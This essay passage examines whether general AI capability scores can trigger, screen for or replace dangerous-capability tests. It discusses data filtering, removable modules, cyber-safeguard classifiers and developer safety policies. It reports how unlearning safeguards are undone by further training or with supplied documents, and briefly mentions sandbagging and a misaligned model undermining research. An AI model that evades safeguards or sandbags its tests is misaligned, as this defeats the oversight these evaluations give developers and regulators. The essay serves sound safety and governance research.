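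One alternative is to let the model read the hazardous text but keep what it learns in a removable part. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a module, a small group of extra neurons, for each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. When the model reads virology text, it uses its general knowledge to predict the next word, but training mostly updates the virology module. Deleting that module should remove the knowledge. With four modules, a single training run produces 16 possible versions of the model.

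The researchers scored each altered model by finding when in training the baseline model had predicted text equally well. A score of 0.5 for virology, for example, means the altered model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did halfway through training. In models with 800 million parameters, deleting a module removed knowledge of its field nearly as effectively as filtering out that field's text. The models still predicted general text about as well as the baseline.

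Roland and colleagues then repeated the virology test at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Both filtering the data and deleting a module set larger models further behind their baselines on virology. These results seem to contradict the concern about larger models, but every document in these runs had an accurate label. When the researchers hid half of the labels in another experiment, filtering removed much less knowledge than deleting a module did.

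Removing the virology knowledge made models of a given size worse at predicting virology text, but larger models still predicted it better than smaller ones. A researcher who plotted only the filtered models would therefore still find a positive correlation between virology ability and general capability.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that its tests measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks. Predicting text about cybersecurity is very different from breaking into a computer. Anthropic hasn't used the paper's method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

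### Unlearning after training

The 2024 paper that introduced WMDP also introduced RMU, a method of modifying a finished model that is cheaper than retraining it from scratch. RMU trains the model so that its internal activity is scrambled when it reads hazardous text but stays close to the original on ordinary text. The treated models did much worse on WMDP and nearly as well as before on general tests, so at first the method seemed to have separated hazardous knowledge from general capability.

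Later tests suggested that such methods mostly hide knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that researchers have consistently undone safeguards of this type within several hundred steps of further training, and sometimes far fewer. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which similarly scrambles a model's internal activity. Its protection faded quickly even when they trained the model on harmless text unrelated to biology. A company that adapted such a model for its own customers could remove the safeguard by accident.

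Roland and colleagues found the same weakness in another unlearning method. After further training on the removed subjects, the treated model recovered almost to the baseline's level, while the filtered and modular models stayed well below it. The treated model must have retained the knowledge in some form, or it couldn't have recovered so easily.

A model that has been through unlearning can therefore have a large negative residual and still retain hazardous knowledge. Its low score on a test of that knowledge is more like a refusal, since it reflects how the model currently behaves. For an open-weight model, evaluators would need to know how much effort it takes to restore the score.

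### Claude Opus 4.7

Filtering and unlearning mainly target knowledge, but in April 2026 Anthropic tried to hold back a skill. When it launched Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but it didn't explain how. Opus 4.7 was also supposed to be better than Opus 4.6 at most other things, so this is close to a direct test of whether a developer can raise general capability without raising attack skill.

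General capability did rise. The Decoder reports a large gain on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, and thezvi notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model was almost exactly on the trend line of Anthropic's general index. The cyber results in the table also come from thezvi's commentary, which draws on Anthropic's system card.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
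| OfficeQA Pro | 57.1% | 80.6% | – |
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws in real software | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147: partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | – |
| Firefox 147: complete exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

General scores rose from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 while several cyber scores didn't, but this is weak evidence that the two capabilities separated. Cybench was nearly saturated, so it could hardly have shown an improvement. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 produced complete exploits in about two of 250 attempts and Opus 4.7 in about three, which is too few for a reliable comparison. CyberGym is more informative because it has 1,507 tasks and left plenty of room for improvement. But chance could still move the difference between the two models' scores by about three points in either direction, so Opus 4.7 might be slightly better than Opus 4.6 or a few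 points worse.

Partial success in the Firefox test rose considerably from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.8 lists a lower figure for Opus 4.7, 35.2%, without explaining the difference. Both figures are well above the 22.8% for Opus 4.6, so whatever Anthropic did, it didn't hold back every attack skill.

Scores on individual tests also fall for unrelated reasons. On BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for hard-to-find facts, Opus 4.7 scored 79.3%, down from 83.7% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not announce any attempt to make the model worse at searching. A drop of less than a point on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate reduction.

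The large gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on complete exploits is also not evidence that developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general ones. Opus 4.6 was just as far behind Mythos Preview, and Anthropic hadn't announced any attempt to reduce that older model's cyber skills. Mythos Preview is also more capable in general.

The best comparison would be with a model trained the same way as Opus 4.7 but without the attempted reduction. Anthropic hasn't published results for one. The next model, Opus 4.8, gives a rough idea of how much an ordinary upgrade might add. With safeguards off, it scored 78.8% on CyberGym, 5.7 points more than Opus 4.7. If the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 would normally have brought a similar gain, Anthropic's efforts lowered Opus 4.7's score by about six points. But one upgrade is a poor guide to another, and Opus 4.8 may have gained more than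 usual because Anthropic stopped trying to limit this capability.

The published data are consistent with either a small real separation on some cyber tasks or no separation. They don't show that Anthropic removed attack skill from a model that kept improving in other areas.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic didn't specifically train for cyber tasks, provides somewhat better evidence. As described earlier, it made progress on nearly as many targets as Mythos 5 but completed far fewer exploits. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weakness on the most dangerous tasks partly to avoiding the relevant training. If this is right, a developer can limit a model's ability to carry out the final steps of an attack by choosing what to train it on, though its ability to carry out the earlier steps will still improve along with its general coding.

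### Refusing less and being able to do more

Many of the differences between public products come from blocking, which can look like a separation of capabilities. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on CyberGym both with and without their cyber safeguards:

| Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 1.0% |

Opus 4.7 appears to be seven times as capable as its successor when safeguards are on, but it is slightly weaker when they are off. The safeguards are classifiers that monitor the models' internal activity and block some exchanges. By default, they block activities that almost always have a harmful purpose, such as making a computer worm, and risky work that can be legitimate, such as writing exploits. They usually allow users to search for flaws in software, because many defenders need to do this.

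Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for an exemption that makes the product refuse less, but the underlying model has the same skills. Creating a more capable variant requires an addition such as further training, a removable module or better tools.

To tell whether one product is more capable than another or only refuses less, evaluators should switch off blocking in both and give them the same tools and token budget. If their scores still differ, the higher-scoring product is more capable.

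For comparison with their modules, Roland and colleagues took a filtered model and trained a small add-on to it for each dual-use field. With an add-on attached, the model predicted text in that field better than the filtered model alone did, while its general performance stayed about the same. The data for each field amounted to roughly 40 million tokens, against 16 billion tokens of general text. At this small scale, researchers could raise a model's knowledge of one sensitive field with very little data and barely any change in its general score.

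### Biological models with little general ability

Biological sequence models take this specialisation much further by learning from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life and can generate sequences about a million base pairs long. It isn't built to answer exam questions or write software, so a general index made of such tests can't measure its capabilities.

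Models of this type can still generate working genomes. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting phages were viable. In chemistry, researchers used a drug discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead, and within hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including some known chemical warfare agents.

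These abilities fall well short of a weapon. Someone with a list of toxic molecules still has to synthesize them, and a virus that infects bacteria is harmless to people. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has taken an AI-designed human pathogen from design to experimental validation. To be dangerous, a new sequence would also need traits such as efficient replication, transmissibility and virulence. They also describe a study which found that Evo 2's viable phage genomes were close to known ones. It isn't clear how far current sequence models meet the stricter CSIS standard, which counts a skill as dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on harm.

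Evo 2's developers tried to separate useful biology from dangerous biology by leaving viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Another team later partly reversed the effect by training the model further, and their version had a modest ability to identify COVID-19 variants that could evade immunity. As with language models, filtering the data made the ability harder, but not impossible, to obtain.

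Correlation studies usually leave out sequence models because they have no general capability score. This makes general scores look more informative than they are, since the missing models are the ones most likely to combine a specialised biological skill with little general ability. There are many of them. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools. The survey covered 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

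General capability may still affect what people can do with these tools. Specialised models are hard for novices to operate, but general models can increasingly do it for them. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, without human guidance, designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that laboratory tests confirmed the designs. A sequence model's own danger may have little to do with general capability, but the combined danger could rise as the general model improves.

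### Recovering what was removed

A good general model might be able to make up for the knowledge its developer removed by using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by writing 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Although their training had left them without knowledge of the subject, the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, as the baseline model did.

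A simple model shows how the value of filtering depends on reading skill:

chance of a correct answer = k + (1 − k) × a × r

Here k is the chance that the model already knows the answer, a is the chance that it can find a document containing it, and r is the chance that it uses the document correctly. Suppose filtering lowers k from 0.6 to 0.1 and a is 0.5. A model that uses documents poorly (r = 0.4) would score 68% without filtering and 28% with it, a difference of 40 points. A model that uses them well (r = 0.9) would score 78% and about 51%, a difference of about 28 points.

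If no suitable document were available, filtering would lower both models' scores by 50 points. Filtering should therefore be most useful for knowledge that is hard to find. Models that can search the web, run software and work for hours will find more documents and use them better, so the objection will get stronger over time. O'Brien has written that aggressive filtering may work for a while but won't keep working as capabilities improve. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* raises the related possibility that future models might work out the missing knowledge themselves.

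Combining defences can help. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models became worse at using biology documents supplied to them, which filtering alone had not achieved. But none of the combinations the researchers tested withstood every attack.

Even if developers can't separate every dangerous capability from general ones, they may be able to separate some. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can remove precise scientific facts because those facts come from a small subset of documents. They contrast this with tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge and which filtering doesn't reliably prevent. Reasoning and coding are probably even harder to isolate, since models learn them from much of their training data and paying customers rely on them. Removing enough material to stop a model from understanding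 how programs fail would probably also make it worse at repairing them.

The same experiment supports both the objection and the reply, because filtering removed the facts, but the models' general reading ability made up for the loss when someone supplied a document. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

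This suggests that removal should work better in biology than in cyber, where much of the skill is ordinary programming. But even the biology results cover only part of what an attacker would need. The filtering experiments measured how well models answered short questions or predicted text. They did not test the practical troubleshooting in the Virology Capabilities Test, where reasoning may matter more than recall, or whether people with a filtered model did worse in a laboratory.

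## Using a general score to decide when, or whether, to test for danger

A developer or regulator could use a general score to reduce dangerous-capability testing in three ways. They could use it as a trigger, testing for danger whenever the score has risen by a set amount; as a screen, skipping the tests for models with low scores; or as a substitute, estimating danger from the score without running any dangerous-capability tests.

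The table gives an invented rule for each use, based on the ECI, and shows what its mistakes would cost.

| Use | Invented rule | If the rule misses a dangerous model | If the rule is too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Test again after a rise of 5 points | The model has too few safeguards until the next round of tests | Experts spend weeks on a minor update, and the release may be late |
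| Screen | Skip the tests below 140 | Nobody tests the model, so the danger may only come to light through misuse | Developers of weak models pay for tests that find nothing |
| Substitute | Add safeguards above 155 | No later test corrects the mistake | Harmless models get safeguards that block legitimate users |

A simple rule for when a test is worth its cost is:

q × d × L > C

A test is worth running if qdL > C, where q is the chance that the model is dangerous, d is the chance that the test would detect the danger, L is the harm that detection would prevent, and C is the cost of testing, including delay. Suppose a test costs $500,000, detects danger 80% of the time and would prevent $100 million of harm. It is worth running if q is above about 0.6%, so a general score can justify skipping it only by showing that danger is very unlikely. Lowering the estimate of q from 30% to 10% wouldn't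 change the decision.

The developer pays for the test, but other people would suffer most of the harm. If the developer counted only 5% of the harm as its own loss, it would test only when q was above 12.5%. This is one reason for regulators to set the rule.

How much harm a test prevents also depends on how easily the developer can reverse a release. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer that can quickly modify a deployment can gather evidence and still intervene, although this helps little against sudden, severe harm. After a late test, a developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model.

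### Triggers in company policies

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one. A model met this standard if its effective compute was at least four times as high or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Other models needed no further testing, though the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order an assessment.

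Effective compute expresses a model's performance as an amount of training compute. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times as high, even if the improvement came entirely from better algorithms. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training on a weighted mix of data, such as coding and science, relevant to its capability thresholds. The measure was therefore between a general score and a dangerous-capability score. Anthropic called the method an open research question and had no equivalent measure for improvements made after pre-training, so it measured those by time, in months.

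Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress were twice as fast, so that effective compute grew 81-fold in a year, the fourfold increase would take only 3.8 months and would come first. The compute condition therefore mainly guarded against unusually fast progress.

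The rule also prevented danger from building up unnoticed over many small releases, because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed. If every release raised effective compute by 30%, the sixth release after an assessment would have about 4.8 times the effective compute of the assessed model and would need a new assessment. Meta's comparison of Code World Model with other open-weight models had no such fixed starting point.

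Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, about three months after Claude Opus 4, and found that the model met neither condition. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the company voluntarily ran some automated tests. The company ran no trials with human participants, no expert red-teaming (simulated attacks or misuse by specialists) and no new pre-release tests with government partners.

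| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench subset, 35 challenges | 16 solved | 18 solved |
| Hard software repairs, 42 problems | 16.6 solved on average | 18.4 solved on average |
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |

These results support Anthropic's judgement that the update was minor, but the tests could have detected only a fairly large change. With 35 hacking challenges, the margin of error on the difference between two independent success rates would be about 23 percentage points, though the real margin is probably narrower because both models tried the same challenges. Opus 4.1 already had the stricter safeguards that Anthropic had given Opus 4 as a precaution, so the remaining question was whether it needed even stricter ones.

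Anthropic originally set the time limit at three months, but doubled it in October 2024 because the shorter limit had led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. In its update log, Anthropic (2026) says that its last tests under the old policy finished three days late, and that some lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Requiring tests more often may therefore make them worse.

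Under its 2026 policy, which has no numerical trigger, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The risks named in this rule are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. Cyber attacks aren't on the list, although cyber capabilities have recently advanced fastest. Anthropic still publishes cyber results in its system cards.

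The new wording lets Anthropic respond to a dangerous change that its compute measure would have missed, but it is also harder for outsiders to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. The paper found that vague commitments often made it difficult to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. Vagueness could also become a legal problem, because California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy, and the paper notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

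OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its December 2023 draft Preparedness Framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead applied to particular kinds of release, including every new frontier model. It combined automated tests, which OpenAI could run often, with deeper studies to check their findings. The automated tests come first, and they measure dangerous capabilities rather than producing a general score.

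### Screens based on compute

Training compute is even easier to use than a general score because a developer can estimate it before training starts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers with many research groups may exempt models below a set amount of compute from dangerous-capability assessment, but not specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. If the exemption covered specialised models, developers would skip assessing some of the models whose biological skills a general score is least able to predict.

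The EU's AI Act uses a similar threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce its risks, among other duties. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

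A fixed compute threshold catches fewer dangerous models as algorithms improve. If efficiency improved threefold each year, as in Anthropic's example, after two years a developer could match the original 10²⁵-operation model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. Compute also doesn't capture the effect of later training, which can be large, as the two versions of GPT-4o showed for persuasion. One advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can't lower its compute figure by choosing different benchmarks or holding back effort in a test.

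### Inferring safety from an already assessed model

Developers can also compare a new model with one they have already assessed. The Frontier Model Forum describes two such arguments. A new model may be acceptable because it is less capable than a model already judged safe without safeguards. It may also be acceptable if it is about as capable as a model judged safe with safeguards and has similar safeguards itself.

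Anthropic used this kind of reasoning for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. It concluded that the model didn't advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risk remained low with its existing safeguards. For automated research, it noted that the model's capabilities fell between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic still ran biological, cyber and research tests, so it used the comparison to interpret the results rather than to decide whether to test.

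The comparison did not account for how many people could use each model. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations but released Opus 4.8 to the public. A weaker model can add more risk if many more people can use it. Anthropic therefore considered further ways a misaligned Opus 4.8 might cause harm, such as by undermining research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments.

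The EU's code of practice for developers similarly allows lighter evaluation of a model that is at least as safe as a reference model that has already been assessed. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences. Because models with similar scores can still differ in how dangerous they are, the developer must also have found no materially different ways for the new model to cause harm, and know of no change in its design, behaviour or safeguards that could reasonably increase the risk.

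In the invented data from earlier, general and dangerous capability have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose the reference model is exactly as dangerous as its general score predicts. A new model with the same general score then has a 50% chance of being more dangerous than the reference model. For that chance to fall to 5%, the new model's general score must be about 0.8 standard deviations lower.

A smaller gap may be enough if the two models are closely related. Models trained from the same base model usually share many strengths and weaknesses, so their residuals should be similar. An inference from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 is therefore more convincing than one between two developers' models with equal general scores. But the argument is weaker if the developer has added training in a dangerous field.

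### The argument for substitution

The case for replacing dangerous-capability tests altogether can be set out as four premises:

1. Dangerous tasks use the abilities that general tests measure.
2. The relation between general and dangerous scores will hold for the next model.
3. The residuals are small compared with the distance to the capability threshold.
4. The dangerous-capability tests used to establish the relation track real harm.

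If all four premises are true, a developer can infer from a model's general score whether it needs extra safeguards. Using the score as a trigger or a screen requires much weaker assumptions. A trigger can work if dangerous capability rarely jumps while the general score stays the same, and a screen requires the third premise to hold only for weak models.

### Do general tests measure the relevant abilities?

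Using a general score to decide when to test is most plausible for automated AI research, because Anthropic defines that danger partly by general progress, which a general index measures directly. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, one way to cross the threshold is for aggregate AI capabilities to advance at both twice the expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate observed before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic measures that earlier rate over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the acceleration.

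Even so, the index can't show why a company is progressing at a given rate. A company might progress faster because it hired more people or bought more computers. It might also progress at a steady rate because AI research tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic wouldn't count this last case as crossing the threshold, since the trend might continue.

Cyber attacks also rely heavily on abilities that general benchmarks test, as the gains of Claude Opus 5 suggested. General scores are a weaker guide to danger in biology, where success depends partly on manual work. The Frontier Model Forum recommends, for example, thorough tests of a model with a new modality that could help with laboratory work, such as a new way to take in images or sound, even if the model is below the frontier on general benchmarks.

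Danger can also come from combining models. If one is good at ideas and another at carrying them out, an attacker could use both to do what neither could do alone. The models' general scores, even if accurate, would not measure what the pair can do. Dangerous-capability tests usually examine one model at a time too, but a developer can extend them to a combination of models and tools once it has identified the threat.

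A weaker version of the premise would cover only fields where the general index includes closely related tasks. A developer could then use the general score in place of dangerous-capability tests for some coding-based skills, but not for biology or persuasion. The developer would still need dangerous-capability tests to decide which fields qualified.

### Will the relation hold for the next model?

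Researchers have tried to forecast difficult capabilities from general ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues summarised models' benchmark results in a few principal components, then used these to predict performance on harder tasks. Their basic method fits a curve of this form:

predicted score = σ(a + b × G)

*G* is general capability, *σ* is the logistic function, *a* sets where the curve begins to rise, and *b* sets how steeply it rises. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the performance of stronger ones, including GPT-4, on several tests of agents, but those tests covered ordinary tasks, not cyber attacks.

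*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) used release dates to predict models' future general capability, measured by ratings from users' votes on chatbot answers, and then used those ratings to predict agents' benchmark scores. It applied this method to Cybench and to ordinary coding and research tasks. It forecast that at the start of 2026, agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, and the best agents would score 87%. Developers' best published scores by then were about 80%.

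This was a good forecast of general coding progress, but the 33-point range shows how much scores depend on elicitation. The forecast's success also doesn't show that the method can forecast danger. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96% on Cybench in February 2026, so even a perfect forecast of later models' scores on it could have shown almost no further progress.

The important change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was in writing exploits. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.6 produced complete exploits in 0.8% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 72%, so the odds of success rose about 320-fold. On CyberGym, which tests a different cyber skill, reproducing known flaws, the success rate rose only from 74% to 83%, and the odds 1.7-fold. The 320-fold figure is very imprecise because Opus 4.6 had so few successes, but even if its true success rate was as high as 3%, the odds rose more than 80-fold.

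A forecaster would have had little chance of predicting this from earlier models' complete exploits. Suppose a model with a G of 2 succeeds in 0.8% of attempts, and the next model has a G of 3. The next model will succeed about 2% of the time if b is 1, and about 54% of the time if b is 5. A model with a G of 1 would succeed less than 0.3% of the time in either case, so a few hundred attempts with it could hardly show which value of b is right. Even if the general score is accurate and the curve has the right shape, no one can tell how steep the curve is until some models begin to succeed.

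Partial credit can help detect progress on difficult tasks earlier, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. But it can also mislead. In the Firefox test, for example, Opus 4.7 improved on partial success without producing many more complete exploits.

A developer could also update the relation between general and dangerous-capability scores after every release. This is reasonable if the general score is used as a trigger or screen, because some models still go through dangerous-capability tests and provide new data. If the general score replaced those tests entirely, the developer would have no new dangerous-capability scores and couldn't tell when the relation had changed. To detect a change, it would have to keep testing at least some models, including some it expected to be harmless.

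Developers' experience also gives little support for precise forecasts. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a sixfold safety buffer. A model that really was six times below a threshold in effective compute could grow fourfold before the next assessment and still be 1.5 times below it. But in its 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that the tests in one field weren't designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict one. It thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and it dropped the sixfold requirement.

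### Are the residuals small compared with the distance to the threshold?

This premise is most plausible for models far below the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum accepts skipping deeper tests after modest gains on automated benchmarks if a model seems far from any threshold, because it would still not be close even if the measurement error were large. This reasoning becomes unreliable near a threshold, where a small gain in a benchmark score could matter.

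A margin that looks safe can also disappear quickly. If effective compute grew ninefold in a year, a model family at one-sixth of an effective-compute threshold would reach it in just under ten months. A screen that was never updated would become less protective even if the original estimate had been correct.

More basically, developers often can't calculate the distance. Anthropic's 2026 policy, for instance, describes a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. No particular ECI or percentage score corresponds to this description. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on how well they defined the amount of risk they would tolerate, partly because the definitions used subjective words such as "severe".

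Developers could avoid this problem by comparing the new model with an assessed one instead of with a threshold. But models with equal general scores can differ greatly in the relevant skill. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, for example, were level on Anthropic's general index but far apart on complete exploits. If the threshold for safeguards fell between their exploit results, the general index couldn't have shown which model needed them.

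A developer could miss fewer dangerous models by using a wide safety margin, adding safeguards at a general score well below the point where it expects danger. But this would block more legitimate chemistry, biology and security work. Some developers might accept that for a few sensitive subjects, but it would be a serious drawback in cyber, where many ordinary customers need help finding and fixing flaws.

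### Do dangerous-capability tests track real harm?

The earlier correlations are between two sets of test scores. They help predict harm from a general score only if the dangerous-capability test itself predicts harm. Suppose general capability correlates at 0.9 with scores on a biology test, and those scores correlate at 0.6 with people's success in a laboratory. If general capability affects laboratory success only through what the biology test measures, the two correlate at 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54.

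That assumption could be wrong in either direction. A general score might include planning skills that the biology test misses, or it might include abilities that are useless in a laboratory. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.6, the third correlation could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.89, so a researcher would have to measure it.

The evidence on real outcomes is uneven. CSIS argues that as models become more intelligent, they do not become more dangerous at the same rate in every field, because fields differ in the physical and institutional barriers that remain. For example, models had a large effect on written protocols, but the laboratory trial had a null result. In cyber, a realistic test and a real attack can involve nearly the same actions, so it is easier to accept that test results indicate real danger.

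A defender of substitution could say that this objection applies just as much to dangerous-capability tests. A basic biology quiz, for example, may well be no better a guide to harm than a general score. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using more realistic simulations to find out which scores on narrower tests correspond to worrying abilities. Such simulations could show that a particular test is useless, or that a general score predicts real success better. Either way, the developer would have to study danger directly before it could justify relying on the general score.

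### When a general score gives the earlier warning

A general score is sometimes a better warning than a dangerous-capability test. These tests may reveal little about a model that is still in training, especially before it has learned to follow instructions. At that stage, a developer can already measure perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts the next token in a text. The Frontier Model Forum recommends perplexity as a more continuous measure of progress, along with general benchmarks, which can reveal jumps that specialised tests miss.

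If indicators of a model's general capability jump unexpectedly during training, the developer can strengthen security for the rest of the run and restrict access within the company without waiting for a full assessment. Acting early matters because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release.

Poor elicitation is another reason to look at general progress. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time. An evaluator who allows one attempt will usually see it fail, while one who allows 30, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.1 on Cybench, will see at least one success about 79% of the time. If the general score has risen sharply but a dangerous-capability score from a hurried test hasn't, the developer has good reason to repeat the test with more effort.

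Saturation can hide progress in the same way. Cybench was too close to saturation to show any improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 was much better at reasoning about documents, which couldn't show whether its attack skill had improved but was a sign that it needed harder cyber tests. Such tests can take months to build, as AISI's Zero Energy did.

In at least one case, a comparison of general capabilities has already replaced a threshold test as a reason to act. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. By early 2026, it found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, and the assessments required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It concluded that Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold,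 but still published a sabotage risk report for it.

General benchmarks also saturate, and changes to an index can move a model several places in the ranking. A developer that relies on a general score for early warning needs difficult, current benchmarks and consistent elicitation, much as it would for a dangerous-capability test.

Comparing the two kinds of score can also reveal errors in either one. A dangerous-capability score far below what the general score predicts may be a sign of refusals, poor elicitation or sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum says that unexpectedly low results may justify more thorough tests for this reason. A developer that replaces its dangerous-capability tests with a general score cannot make this comparison.
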